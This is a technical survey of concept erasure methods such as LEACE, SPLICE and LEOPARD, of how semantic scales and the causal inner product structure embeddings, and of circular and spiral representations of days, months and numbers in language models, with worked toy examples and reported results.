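LEACE does less well when concepts are correlated. Suppose that s and t have a correlation of 0.5, so film praise and restaurant complaints each make up 37.5% of the texts, and the other two combinations 12.5% each. The covariance with sentiment is now (1, 0, 0) + 0.5(0.6, 0.8, 0), and subtracting s times this vector leaves

(t − 0.5s)(0.6, 0.8, 0).

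Erasing sentiment reduces the variance along the topic vector by a quarter, from 1 to 0.75. The common combinations, film praise and restaurant complaints, become harder to tell apart because their values along this vector are now 0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as before. Film complaints, now at 1.5, and restaurant praise, now at −1.5, have moved further apart.

Sentiment can also still be recovered. Praise is at 0.5 and −1.5, and complaints are at −0.5 and 1.5. Both groups average 0, as the guarantee requires, but a non-linear classifier with three cut-offs identifies sentiment perfectly. Even a single cut-off at 0 is right 75% of the time, because the sign still indicates the topic, which matches the sentiment in 75% of texts. Logistic regression would not learn that cut-off, since its loss is lowest with a weight of 0. A test that trains a logistic regression probe on the erased data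 would therefore indicate that the erasure had fully succeeded.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of recovering sentiment here. Anyone who knows the topic can guess the sentiment from the correlation, even without the embedding. The embedding also contains information about sentiment beyond what the topic provides, because complaints score exactly 1 higher than praise within each topic. The paper proves that, when the two concepts are correlated, no method can make sentiment linearly unreadable both across the whole collection and within each topic while keeping a linear topic signal.

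Suppose the average of some linear score depends only on topic and is d higher for films. Films make up 75% of the praise and 25% of the complaints, so praise scores 0.5d higher on average. Erasing sentiment across the whole collection requires this difference to be 0, so d must be 0 and the average score is the same across topics.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, erases the concept only within each value of the useful label. In the toy example, it leaves t(1.1, 0.8, 0), which predicts sentiment only because sentiment correlates with topic. Fitting TC-LEACE requires both labels, but applying it to new texts does not.

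He and colleagues tested these ideas on image embeddings. In one set of chest X-rays, 88% of the images that show a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. The researchers wanted to keep the diagnosis but hide the tube, which reveals past treatment. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. A test that did not hold the diagnosis fixed might have missed this leakage, because the embedding alone predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis did. LEACE also made linear classifiers less accurate on the diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of that accuracy but left similar leakage within each diagnosis.

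### Protecting the information a task needs

Holstege and colleagues propose SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE. It erases the concept in the same linear sense but also keeps the embeddings' covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. Among the maps that meet both conditions, it uses the one that moves the embeddings least. Both conditions can be met only if the covariance with the task label does not lie entirely in the directions that must be removed.

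On the correlated toy example, with topic as the task, SPLICE leaves (t − 0.5s)(1.47, 1.07, 0). This is the same mixture of topic and sentiment that LEACE leaves, but multiplied by a longer vector in a different direction. SPLICE therefore can't restore what erasure removed, but it makes the remaining topic signal stronger for a later step that has fixed weights or penalises large weights.

Holstege and colleagues used SPLICE and LEACE to remove language information from fine-tuned multilingual E5 embeddings of user comments, then trained a classifier to detect toxic comments. They varied how strongly toxicity was correlated with language in the training data, and tested on comments where the two were uncorrelated. As the training correlation grew stronger, the classifier stayed more accurate with SPLICE than with LEACE. According to their theorem, this advantage depends on the classifier's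 regularisation and should disappear without it.

Inside a language model, the weights are usually fixed. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentences about professions and measured how two scores for each profession affected the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. One score reflects gender stereotypes, as with "plumber", and the other reflects gender in the word's meaning, as with "waitress". Each figure is the factor by which the odds change when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

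| Treatment of final hidden states | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, meaning | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods remove the effect of stereotypes and even reverse it slightly. SPLICE preserves more of the effect of meaning, but that effect ends up larger than the original in one model and smaller in the other, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that behaviour is preserved. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when SPLICE should outperform LEACE, that SPLICE can distort the vectors considerably, and that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

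### Later steps that are not linear predictors

Linear erasure can also fail when a later step looks linear. A classifier with several classes computes one linear score per class and picks the highest, and that choice is not a linear function of the embedding. In the correlated toy example, let v be the value that LEACE leaves, and let four classes have the scores

av − a²/2, for a = −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

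The class whose a is nearest to v gets the highest score, so the predicted class shows which of the four combinations of sentiment and topic a text has. If a developer trained a linear classifier to send texts to four departments, each handling one combination, its output could reveal the sentiment of every text. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell constructed cases of this kind in 2023.

Erasing a concept can even add information about it that a non-linear classifier can use. The research group EleutherAI warns of this for Oracle LEACE, a variant that uses each text's true label when editing its embedding. Suppose an embedding contains only the topic t, which matches the sentiment s 75% of the time, with both coded as +1 or −1. Subtracting the mean for each text's own sentiment gives t − 0.5s. The class means are now equal, but the four combinations of topic and sentiment have four different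 values, so a non-linear classifier can identify the sentiment every time. Ordinary LEACE does not use the label of the text it edits, and here it would delete the value entirely. EleutherAI has also derived the smallest edit when the new embedding may be any function of the old one.

To stop non-linear classifiers from recovering a concept, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of embeddings, not only the mean, the same for every value of the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* does this with LEOPARD, a method that learns an orthogonal projection to a number of dimensions chosen by the user. The projection minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between distributions by comparing their averages on a very large set of non-linear functions. With the functions used here, that distance is 0 only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD works better after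 a version of LEACE has removed the linear signal. The results below use this combination and report the accuracy of small neural networks trained on the altered vectors.

| Vectors | Concept removed | Dimensions kept | Accuracy for the concept | Guessing | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | Gender association | 125 | 100% → 51.8% | 50% | Correlation with human similarity ratings: 0.70 → 0.64 |
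| BERT, biographies | Gender | 150 | 99.4% → 55.9% | 53.5% | Accuracy for profession: 80.0% → 65.5% |
| DeepMoji, tweets | Dialect, as a label for race | 15 | 88.0% → 57.2% | 50% | Accuracy for sentiment: 75.8% → 70.2% |

Removing one direction from BERT's embeddings is enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender, but LEOPARD had to remove more than 600 of the 768 dimensions to bring a neural network's accuracy close to chance. If a gender subspace has to contain everything that any classifier could use, it takes up most of the space. This is partly because gender is correlated with profession, so a vector that reveals the profession also helps predict gender. The method may also contribute, since a projection can only delete whole directions. On the tweets, two earlier methods that transform the vectors with neural networks, FaRM and KRaM, were better at both removing dialect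 and preserving sentiment. They reduced accuracy for dialect to 53.7% and kept 73.9% for sentiment. On the biographies, though, they left accuracy for profession at only 55.6% and 51.4%.

In the correlated toy example, no projection can give praise and complaints the same distribution without deleting topic as well.

### Removing language and source from text embeddings

Removing a concept to improve search or clustering can be much less thorough than removing it to keep it secret. Fan and colleagues wanted to compare documents from different sources or in different languages, where a shared style or language can affect similarity more than subject does. Suppose that each centred embedding is a content vector plus v for German or minus v for Italian, and that v is perpendicular to the content. The dot product of two texts then gains |v|² if their languages match and loses |v|² if they don't.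 For a German query, an Italian translation ranks below an unrelated German text unless the dot product of its content with the query's is more than 2|v|² higher. Making the two languages' means equal removes this penalty, even if a neural network could still tell the languages apart.

In the toy example, if the query is a film complaint and all combinations of topic and sentiment are equally common, film praise and restaurant complaints each have a centred cosine of 0 with the query. After LEACE removes sentiment, the nuisance concept, the cosine is 1 for film praise and −1 for restaurant complaints.

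One of Fan and colleagues' tests used summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. For each language pair, they mixed up to 1,024 matched pairs with other summaries that had no counterpart in the pool, fitted LEACE to the language labels, and searched for each document's counterpart. Another test matched summaries of US Supreme Court cases from LexisNexis, a legal database, with those from Wikipedia, and removed the source instead of the language. The table gives recall at 1, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first, before and after erasure.

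| Search | E5-large | Nomic-v2 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and Italian | 0.175 → 0.826 | 0.600 → 0.765 | 0.003 → 0.023 |
| German and French | 0.300 → 0.852 | 0.596 → 0.767 | 0.008 → 0.030 |
| French and Italian | 0.831 → 0.983 | 0.968 → 0.979 | 0.040 → 0.260 |
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 0.209 → 0.381 | 0.254 → 0.384 | 0.231 → 0.313 |

Recall at 1 improved for all ten models in every one of these searches, but the gains varied widely. E5-large had the largest rise in the study, from 0.18 to 0.83. MiniLM is not multilingual, and erasure can't create a match in content that its embeddings lack. Nomic-v2 started high and had less room to improve.

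Clustering also improved. Fan and colleagues grouped US bills, executive orders and newspaper articles into 21 clusters and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common policy area in their cluster. With all three sources together, purity rose from 0.33 to 0.48 for GIST-small and from 0.21 to 0.30 for E5-large. With only orders and newspapers, purity for E5-small was almost unchanged, at 0.289 before and 0.290 after.

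LEACE was fitted to the same documents that it altered, but this does not explain the gains, because the fitting used only each document's language or source, which a user would know, and not which documents belonged together. To see whether erasure damaged anything else, Fan and colleagues applied erasers fitted on one collection to other benchmarks. Scores for two models hardly changed. On a test about consumer contracts, for example, MiniLM scored 0.656 without erasure, and 0.659 and 0.654 with two erasers.

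LEACE helped most where the first principal component accounted for a large share of the variance, and that share had a correlation of 0.79 with the percentage improvement. In the German and French summaries, this component separates the two languages almost exactly. Deleting the first component worked as well as LEACE for the E5 models but made some others slightly worse. For GIST-large on LexisNexis and Wikipedia, deletion lowered recall at 1 from 0.305 to 0.300, while LEACE raised it to 0.414. Fan and colleagues also report that deleting the component greatly reduced the benchmark scores, with MiniLM falling from 0.656 to 0.018 on consumer contracts. Losing one direction out of 384 seems unlikely to explain that drop, because models keep most of their search score after losing half of their coordinates at random. Something else in how they applied this baseline may be responsible.

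Fan and colleagues list several limits. The method needs a label for every document used in fitting, so it can't remove a difference that nobody has recorded. It also needs enough documents per label. Search did not improve when they removed the publisher from English news articles that came from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles. If the unwanted label is correlated with the content, erasing it can distort the content too, as in the toy example.

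Large gains also seem to depend on the kind of search. Fan and colleagues ran 28 standard tests in which a model has to find the translation of a sentence. Erasing language raised one score from 0.283 to 0.500, but more than half of the scores changed by less than 0.01. They cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which LEACE gave mixed results for multilingual search. One possible reason, according to Fan and colleagues, is that ordinary searches match a short query with a long document, whereas their tests match documents of the same kind.

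## Separating concepts whose meanings are correlated

Erasing sentiment also removes part of the topic signal when the two are correlated in a collection of texts. A more balanced collection can fix this, but not when the concepts are related in meaning, as "kind" and "good" are. Researchers disagree about whether such concepts should have perpendicular subspaces. Some regard the overlap as part of what the vectors represent, while others measure angles in a way meant to remove it.

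### Three dimensions in human ratings

In the 1950s, Osgood's group developed the semantic differential, a survey in which people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft–hard or ugly–beautiful. Ratings on different scales are strongly correlated. People tend to describe soft things as kind and strong things as big. Ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales therefore reduce to three main components: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Osgood's group found similar components in many countries.

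Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in the token embeddings of three Gemma 3 language models. They used a recent survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. They kept 28 scales and 301 words that are single tokens. They estimated each scale's displacement vector by taking ten pairs of antonyms, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful", and averaging the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. This average is the scale's axis, and a word's score is the cosine between its embedding and the axis.

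Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis on hidden states from two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters. They represented each word by its hidden state averaged over four short prompts, such as a request to define the word.

| | Token embeddings | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Words and scales | 301 and 28 | 360 and 32 |
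| Correlation of scores with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to over 0.8 |
| Variance of word scores in top three components | 40–55% | Over 70% |
| Variance of the axes in top three components | – | Over 45% (3B), over 33% (70B) |
| Same share if all scales were unrelated | 10.7% | 9.4% |

In both studies, the main component was evaluation, as in the survey, but the others matched less well. In Gemma, the second component was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with blank–colourful and bland–savoury contributing most. In the hidden states, the second and third components did not individually match the survey's, but the three components together spanned a subspace similar to the survey's.

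The axes themselves also overlap, and pairs whose scales were more correlated in the survey tended to have higher cosines. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation between these two measures was 0.76. The cosines were modest, with many below 0.05 and many others between 0.1 and 0.3.

Kozlowski and colleagues then tested whether this overlap affects the model's behaviour. They shifted the embedding of a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" by 0.35 times its length, restored its original length, and asked the model whether winter was more kind or cruel. The side effects on other scales were roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest model, they reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. This pattern is expected from geometry, because if two axes have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word 0.35 units along one also moves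 it about 0.1 units along the other.

Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same relationship in hidden states. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, so the smaller side effects aren't evidence that the larger model separates the concepts better.

### What the choice of scales contributes

The share of variance in three components depends heavily on which scales the researchers include. Suppose 30 scales form three groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.4 within each group and none between groups. Each group produces one component with a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the three components hold 13.8/30, or 46%, of the total. Adding 30 scales that are unrelated to everything else halves this to 23%, even though the original scales are as correlated as before.

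The survey's designers tried to cover a wide range of meanings. They reused 20 scales that psychologists chose in 1958 to cover meaning as fully as possible, and added newer ones such as equal–unequal. Both Kozlowski studies also dropped near-duplicates, such as human–machine, which resembles natural–artificial. Removing duplicates generally lowers the three-component share. However, the scales mostly measure connotations. They don't cover whether a word is French, plural or the name of a food, which a language model also has to represent.

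The analysis also can't find more components than there are scales, a limit that Kozlowski and Boutyline acknowledge. Their 32 axes span at most 32 of the hidden states' 3,072 or 8,192 dimensions. The results show that these scales share a few directions, not that the hidden states as a whole are three-dimensional.

The choice of antonyms may also cause some of the overlap between axes. "Kind" and "cruel" differ in kindness, but also in how much people approve of them. The difference in approval points the same way in every pair like this, so averaging doesn't remove it. Using pairs whose differences in approval point in opposite directions could reduce the overlap. "Extravagant" implies more spending than "thrifty" but less approval, while "generous" implies both more spending and more approval than "stingy". The average of these two differences should mostly reflect spending.

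### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong way to compare concepts in a language model. A transformation of the tokens' output vectors can change the angles between them without affecting any prediction, if the hidden states change to compensate. Training therefore gives no reason to expect those angles to be meaningful.

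Their alternative starts from which concepts can vary independently. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't make both changes at once. A causal inner product is a generalised dot product under which the vectors of any two separable concepts are perpendicular. They propose

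⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted once. This is the same as whitening the output vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product.

The argument for this formula has three steps:

- Assume that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, and that their vectors g₁, …, g_d are linearly independent. Every centred output vector is then a sum z₁g₁ + … + z_d g_d.
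- Assume that the concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Knowing that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The weights z₁, …, z_d then have no covariance with each other.
- The covariance matrix is therefore v₁g₁g₁ᵀ + … + v_d g_d g_dᵀ, where each v is the variance of one weight. With this matrix, gᵢᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ gⱼ is 0 whenever i and j differ.

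In the toy example, multiplying the sentiment vector by the inverse covariance matrix of the first two coordinates gives the readout vector (1, −0.75, 0), which cancels the topic. The two concepts are therefore perpendicular under the causal inner product. Other formulas also make them perpendicular, because each concept's axis can be rescaled separately, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among the formulas.

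Multiplying the output-vector difference between "king" and "queen" by Cov(u)⁻¹ gives a vector that can be added to hidden states. In theory, adding it changes the odds of the feminine word without affecting separable concepts. In tests on Llama 2, adding a gender vector built this way from many word pairs made "queen" more likely relative to "king" after prompts such as "Long live the", but hardly changed the odds of "King" relative to "king".

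Park and colleagues also compared 27 concepts. Most were word forms, such as singular and plural, or pairs of languages. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were close to perpendicular, while related concepts, such as the language pairs, overlapped. Ordinary cosines gave fairly similar results in Llama 2 but not in Gemma 2B, where only the causal inner product separated the concepts.

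### Whether whitening finds the separation or creates it

Near-perpendicular vectors are weak evidence for this theory because whitening makes most vectors nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows this with nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with output vectors from an untrained model. Both produced much the same geometry as real categories in a trained model. Words for joy scattered around zero along the direction for sadness, although one might expect opposites to score negatively.

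The effect arises because the average squared cosine between random pairs of centred, equal-length vectors is 1 divided by the participation ratio. If the ratio is 100, a typical cosine is about 0.1 in magnitude. Whitening raises the ratio to the number of coordinates, which is 4,096 for Llama 2, so a typical cosine is only about 0.016. Unrelated lists of words would therefore look perpendicular whether or not the model represented them as concepts.

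Much of this criticism concerns a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the theory to categories such as "mammal" within "animal". It predicts that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Its supporters compared this with a control that replaces the vector for "animal" with a random vector r. But Lee and colleagues point out that the control had to fail. If m is the vector for "mammal", then m and r are nearly perpendicular, so (m − r) · r is close to −|r|² rather than 0.

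The experiments in *Intricacies* have a weakness too. A reader commented that the direction for a category is calculated from words that include those in its subcategories. Mammals would score highly on both "animal" and "mammal" by construction, and the same would happen with nonsense categories. The resemblance between the real and nonsense plots shows that the plots are a poor test of whether the model has the hierarchy, but not that the model lacks it.

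Unrelated random vectors wouldn't produce the overlaps between related concepts, but shared words in the lists could account for part of the overlap among verb concepts. For example, "accept" is paired with "accepts" for one concept and with "accepted" for another. If two concepts used exactly the same base words, and all the words' vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the concepts' average differences would have a cosine of 0.5. *Separability and Hierarchical Structure in Multilingual LLM Representations* reports a more informative pattern. Across 28 language contrasts in three models, the concepts were largely separable, and the exceptions reflected similarity between languages. Shared tokens may contribute to this pattern too, since related languages have many in common.

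Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the directions of the covariance matrix matter. They used 17 language models and four language pairs to predict a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another. Whitening before aligning the languages beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with a fake matrix, which had the same eigenvalues but random directions, did so in 51.0%. The real directions therefore gave no measurable advantage on this task, although it doesn't directly test whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

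Another of their results fits the theory better. They compared concept directions in final-layer hidden states with the covariance of the output vectors. Taken in order from highest variance, the directions needed to capture half of a concept vector's squared length accounted for 93% of the output vectors' variance on average, compared with 76% for random vectors. Concepts in hidden states thus lie mostly along directions where output vectors vary little. Acharya and colleagues suggest that models move concepts to places where changing them does less damage to grammar. A simpler possibility is that Park and colleagues' formula, which relates concept directions in hidden states to differences between output vectors, is roughly right. The formula multiplies those differences by the inverse covariance, which shrinks components along high-variance directions and enlarges the others, and this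 would produce the observed pattern.

### What each side assumes

Whitening Gemma's token embeddings also lowered the average correlation between word scores and human ratings by about 20%, equivalent to a drop from 0.50 to 0.40. Kozlowski and colleagues, who ran this test, conclude that overlap between axes carries meaning and that whitening distorts it. Another possible explanation is that whitening magnifies low-variance directions, which may be mostly noise when an axis comes from only ten pairs. Repeating the test with a fake covariance matrix would help distinguish these explanations.

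The two sides disagree on several premises, and they also studied different concepts.

| | Overlap is meaningful | Separable concepts should be perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts studied | Connotations, such as kind–cruel | Mostly word forms and languages |
| What determines the right angles | Agreement with human judgements | Which concepts can vary independently |
| Main argument | Shared directions let a model generalise between related properties | An edit to one concept shouldn't change another |
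| Most doubtful assumption | Each antonym pair isolates one property | Separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary |

The argument about generalisation dates from 1986, when Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart proposed that overlapping representations are useful because learning about one thing automatically affects related things. A model that learns something about kind people could then apply some of it to gentle people. The argument for perpendicular concepts is about control, since a developer who makes a description more beautiful may not want it to become kinder as well.

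Part of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of correlation as one. A correlation in the world is a tendency for properties to occur together, such as soft things being gentle. Surveys measure people's beliefs about such tendencies. A correlation in the data is the same kind of tendency within a particular sample of words or texts, so a researcher can change it by choosing a different sample. A correlation in the axes is the cosine between two displacement vectors, which depends on the inner product used to measure angles.

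The correlation between two concepts in the data can differ greatly from the correlation between their scores. In the original toy example, sentiment and topic are uncorrelated in the data, but their axes have a cosine of 0.6. Scoring texts by their dot products with the two axes gives scores with a correlation of 0.88, because each score partly measures the other concept. So high correlations between word scores are not enough to show that the properties themselves are correlated. This may partly explain why the top three components hold more of the variance for word scores than for the axes in the hidden-state study.

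The causal inner product doesn't remove a correlation in the data either. If sentiment and topic are correlated at 0.6 across the texts used to compute the covariance matrix, their true displacement vectors have a cosine of −0.6 after whitening. If the researcher instead estimates the vectors from differences of class means, the cosine is +0.6. Park and colleagues try to avoid such correlations by counting every vocabulary word once instead of sampling from running text. That seems reasonable for language and gender, but is less convincing for kind–cruel and soft–hard. Those two concepts are separable by Park and colleagues' definition, since something can be both soft and cruel, but they are probably correlated across the vocabulary.

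A readout vector can separate two concepts whose axes aren't perpendicular by cancelling one of them, as in the toy example, but this makes the readout more sensitive to noise. If noise is equal in all directions and the displacements have a cosine of c, cancelling the other concept multiplies the noise in the readout by 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.05 for a cosine of 0.3 and 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9. The overlaps that Kozlowski and colleagues found between most pairs of scales therefore don't make it much harder to measure one scale without the other, although cancelling many scales at once could add more noise.

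### Equivalent tests on text embeddings

Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, propose a compromise. Related words can overlap, but their vectors should become perpendicular once we remove what they have in common. For example, "eggplant" and "tomato" are similar largely because both are vegetables. If a, b and c are the vectors for "eggplant", "tomato" and "vegetable", all with length 1, projecting out c leaves a dot product of

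a · b − (a · c)(b · c).

Two words are partially orthogonal given "vegetable" if their embeddings are orthogonal after the component of each along the "vegetable" embedding is removed. If each word has a cosine of 0.8 with "vegetable", partial orthogonality implies that they have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on text embeddings from CLIP, using 49,815 single words. They chose nine categories of ten words each and projected out the embedding of each category's name. Similarities within the named category generally fell more than similarities within the other categories. One exception was that projecting out "food" also reduced the similarity between beverages. This supports the idea only weakly, because projecting out a vector has the largest effect on words close to it. They report how much the similarities fell relative to random words,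 but not whether the remaining similarity was near 0.

They also searched for small sets of words whose removal would make a target word, on average, perpendicular to all the others. The average remaining cosine was 0.345 with one candidate word and 0.008 with ten to choose from. But an average cosine mainly reflects the shared mean, so removing the chosen words may have worked by removing that mean. In another test, projecting out random sets of 50 words made the nearest neighbours of common nouns more closely related in meaning, raising their average score on a dictionary-based similarity measure from 0.343 to 0.422. This improvement could also come from removing the mean and other dominant directions.

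The case for choosing a new inner product is weaker for text-embedding models than for language models. Contrastive training usually compares the outputs of a single encoder by cosine, so stretching the embeddings unevenly would change the training loss. The ordinary angles are therefore part of what the model learned. If queries and documents have separate encoders and are compared by unnormalised dot product, a change to one encoder can compensate for a change to the other, so the loss no longer determines the angles within each encoder's embeddings.

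No published study appears to have repeated the semantic-differential analysis on a model built to embed whole texts. As a small start, researchers could compare the overlap between the directions for medical and psychological urgency in cancer patients' queries with the correlation between the oncologists' grades on the two scales. A fuller test would embed pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as "The nurse was kind" and "The nurse was cruel", and compare the resulting axes with human ratings of the same sentences. It should include scales unrelated to approval, and axes built from random word pairs, to show how much of the overlap comes from the method.

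## Concepts that need several directions or a curved shape

A single direction could represent a scale with two ends, such as kind–cruel, but may not be enough for concepts with more values, such as profession or day of the week. These concepts can still fit in a small flat subspace. Their values may spread out in several directions, like the 28 professions in BERT's vectors, or lie on a curve within the subspace, like a circle in a plane. But a curve can also wind through so many directions that no small subspace holds it, like the 1,000-coordinate curve described earlier. The word "non-linear" can refer to any of these arrangements, but only the winding curve conflicts with the claim that each concept has its own small flat subspace.

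### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are then about 51.4 degrees (360/7) apart.

| Day | Angle | Point | Step to the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0, −0.87) |
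| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | (0.68, −0.54) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.85, 0.19) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.38, 0.78) |

The days need only a plane, and a single rule takes each day to the next:

(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y).

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, moving to the next day is a rotation by 51.4 degrees. The rotation is linear because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Seven such rotations return to the starting day.

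No constant offset takes every day to the next. The steps in the last column point in seven different directions and add up to zero, so averaging them, the usual way to estimate a displacement, gives zero. Arranging the days in a different shape wouldn't help. If adding a vector v always led to the next day, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7v, and therefore v, would have to be 0.

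Linear readouts can still identify the day. The dot product with Monday's point is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other days. Seven such dot products, one per day, identify every day correctly, so the day of the week passes Lee and colleagues' test of linear representation with a tolerance of 0. The best weighted sum for predicting the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, explains only 66% of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but have numbers at opposite ends of the scale.

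### Circles and spirals in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports such circles in hidden states. Its first version was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and the change seems to reflect the debate that followed. Engels and colleagues now agree that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

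Engels et al. (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each form a circle in the right order. The days and months also form circles in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appear in the second and third components, while the first measures how active the group is. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, which needs three dimensions.

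To find such groups automatically, the researchers looked for features that no rotation can split into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test, since a model might store them as two independent numbers. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. The researchers found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

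They also tested whether the models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also forms the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 and 10, so there is no sign that it uses them for this task.

For the two larger models, the researchers moved the hidden state at the day's name to another day's point on a fitted circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire hidden state from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane is therefore sufficient for the task. The rest of the hidden state may also contain information about the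 day, which this test couldn't detect because it held everything outside the plane at its average.

Numbers take a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They model the hidden state for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and the pairs

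cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The result is a spiral that combines one line with four circles. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, and the one with period 2 represents whether the number is odd or even. Adding 1 to the number moves the point a fixed distance along the line and 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees around the circles. The formula has nine terms, so the spiral fits in a flat subspace of nine dimensions (eight if the number a is always whole, because sin(πa) is then always 0).

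To test the formula on GPT-J, they gave the model a problem with the wrong number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the spiral's point for the right one, and recorded how much the right answer's score rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer for the spiral, the original hidden state, its top nine principal components, and a nine-term polynomial in *a*.

| Task | Whole hidden state | Spiral | Principal components | Polynomial |
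|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The spiral captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction but less of what it uses for multiplication and division. A spiral fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, so the results aren't merely due to the formula's flexibility. Because the spiral includes a line, a linear probe can recover the number without revealing the circles.

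### Why a concept might form a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* proposes an explanation and tests it partly on 3,072-coordinate text embeddings from an OpenAI model. The inputs were the dates from "1st January" to "31st December" and a set of sentences that differ only in the name of a colour. In the first three principal components, the dates form a loop in calendar order and the colours form one in the order of the colour wheel.

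The explanation assumes that each value of a concept has its own direction and that nearby values have nearby directions. The directions must then form a shape that one could stretch or bend into the concept's shape, such as a loop for a yearly cycle.

A further assumption is that the cosine between the vectors for two nearby values depends only on the distance d between the values, as a function g(d²) that falls as d grows. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine, which is about −2g′(0)d² for small d because g(0) = 1. Each short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. The curve's length between two dates is the sum of these steps, so it is proportional to the number of days between them, even though the straight-line distance is not.

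For the dates, estimated length along the curve correlated with calendar distance at 0.97. The match for colours was weaker. For years in GPT-2's hidden states, ordinary calendar distance did not fit, but distance in log(2019 − year) gave a correlation of 0.99. This scale, which counts back from GPT-2's release in 2019, spaces recent years further apart. The researchers chose it after the first scale failed, so the close fit is less impressive.

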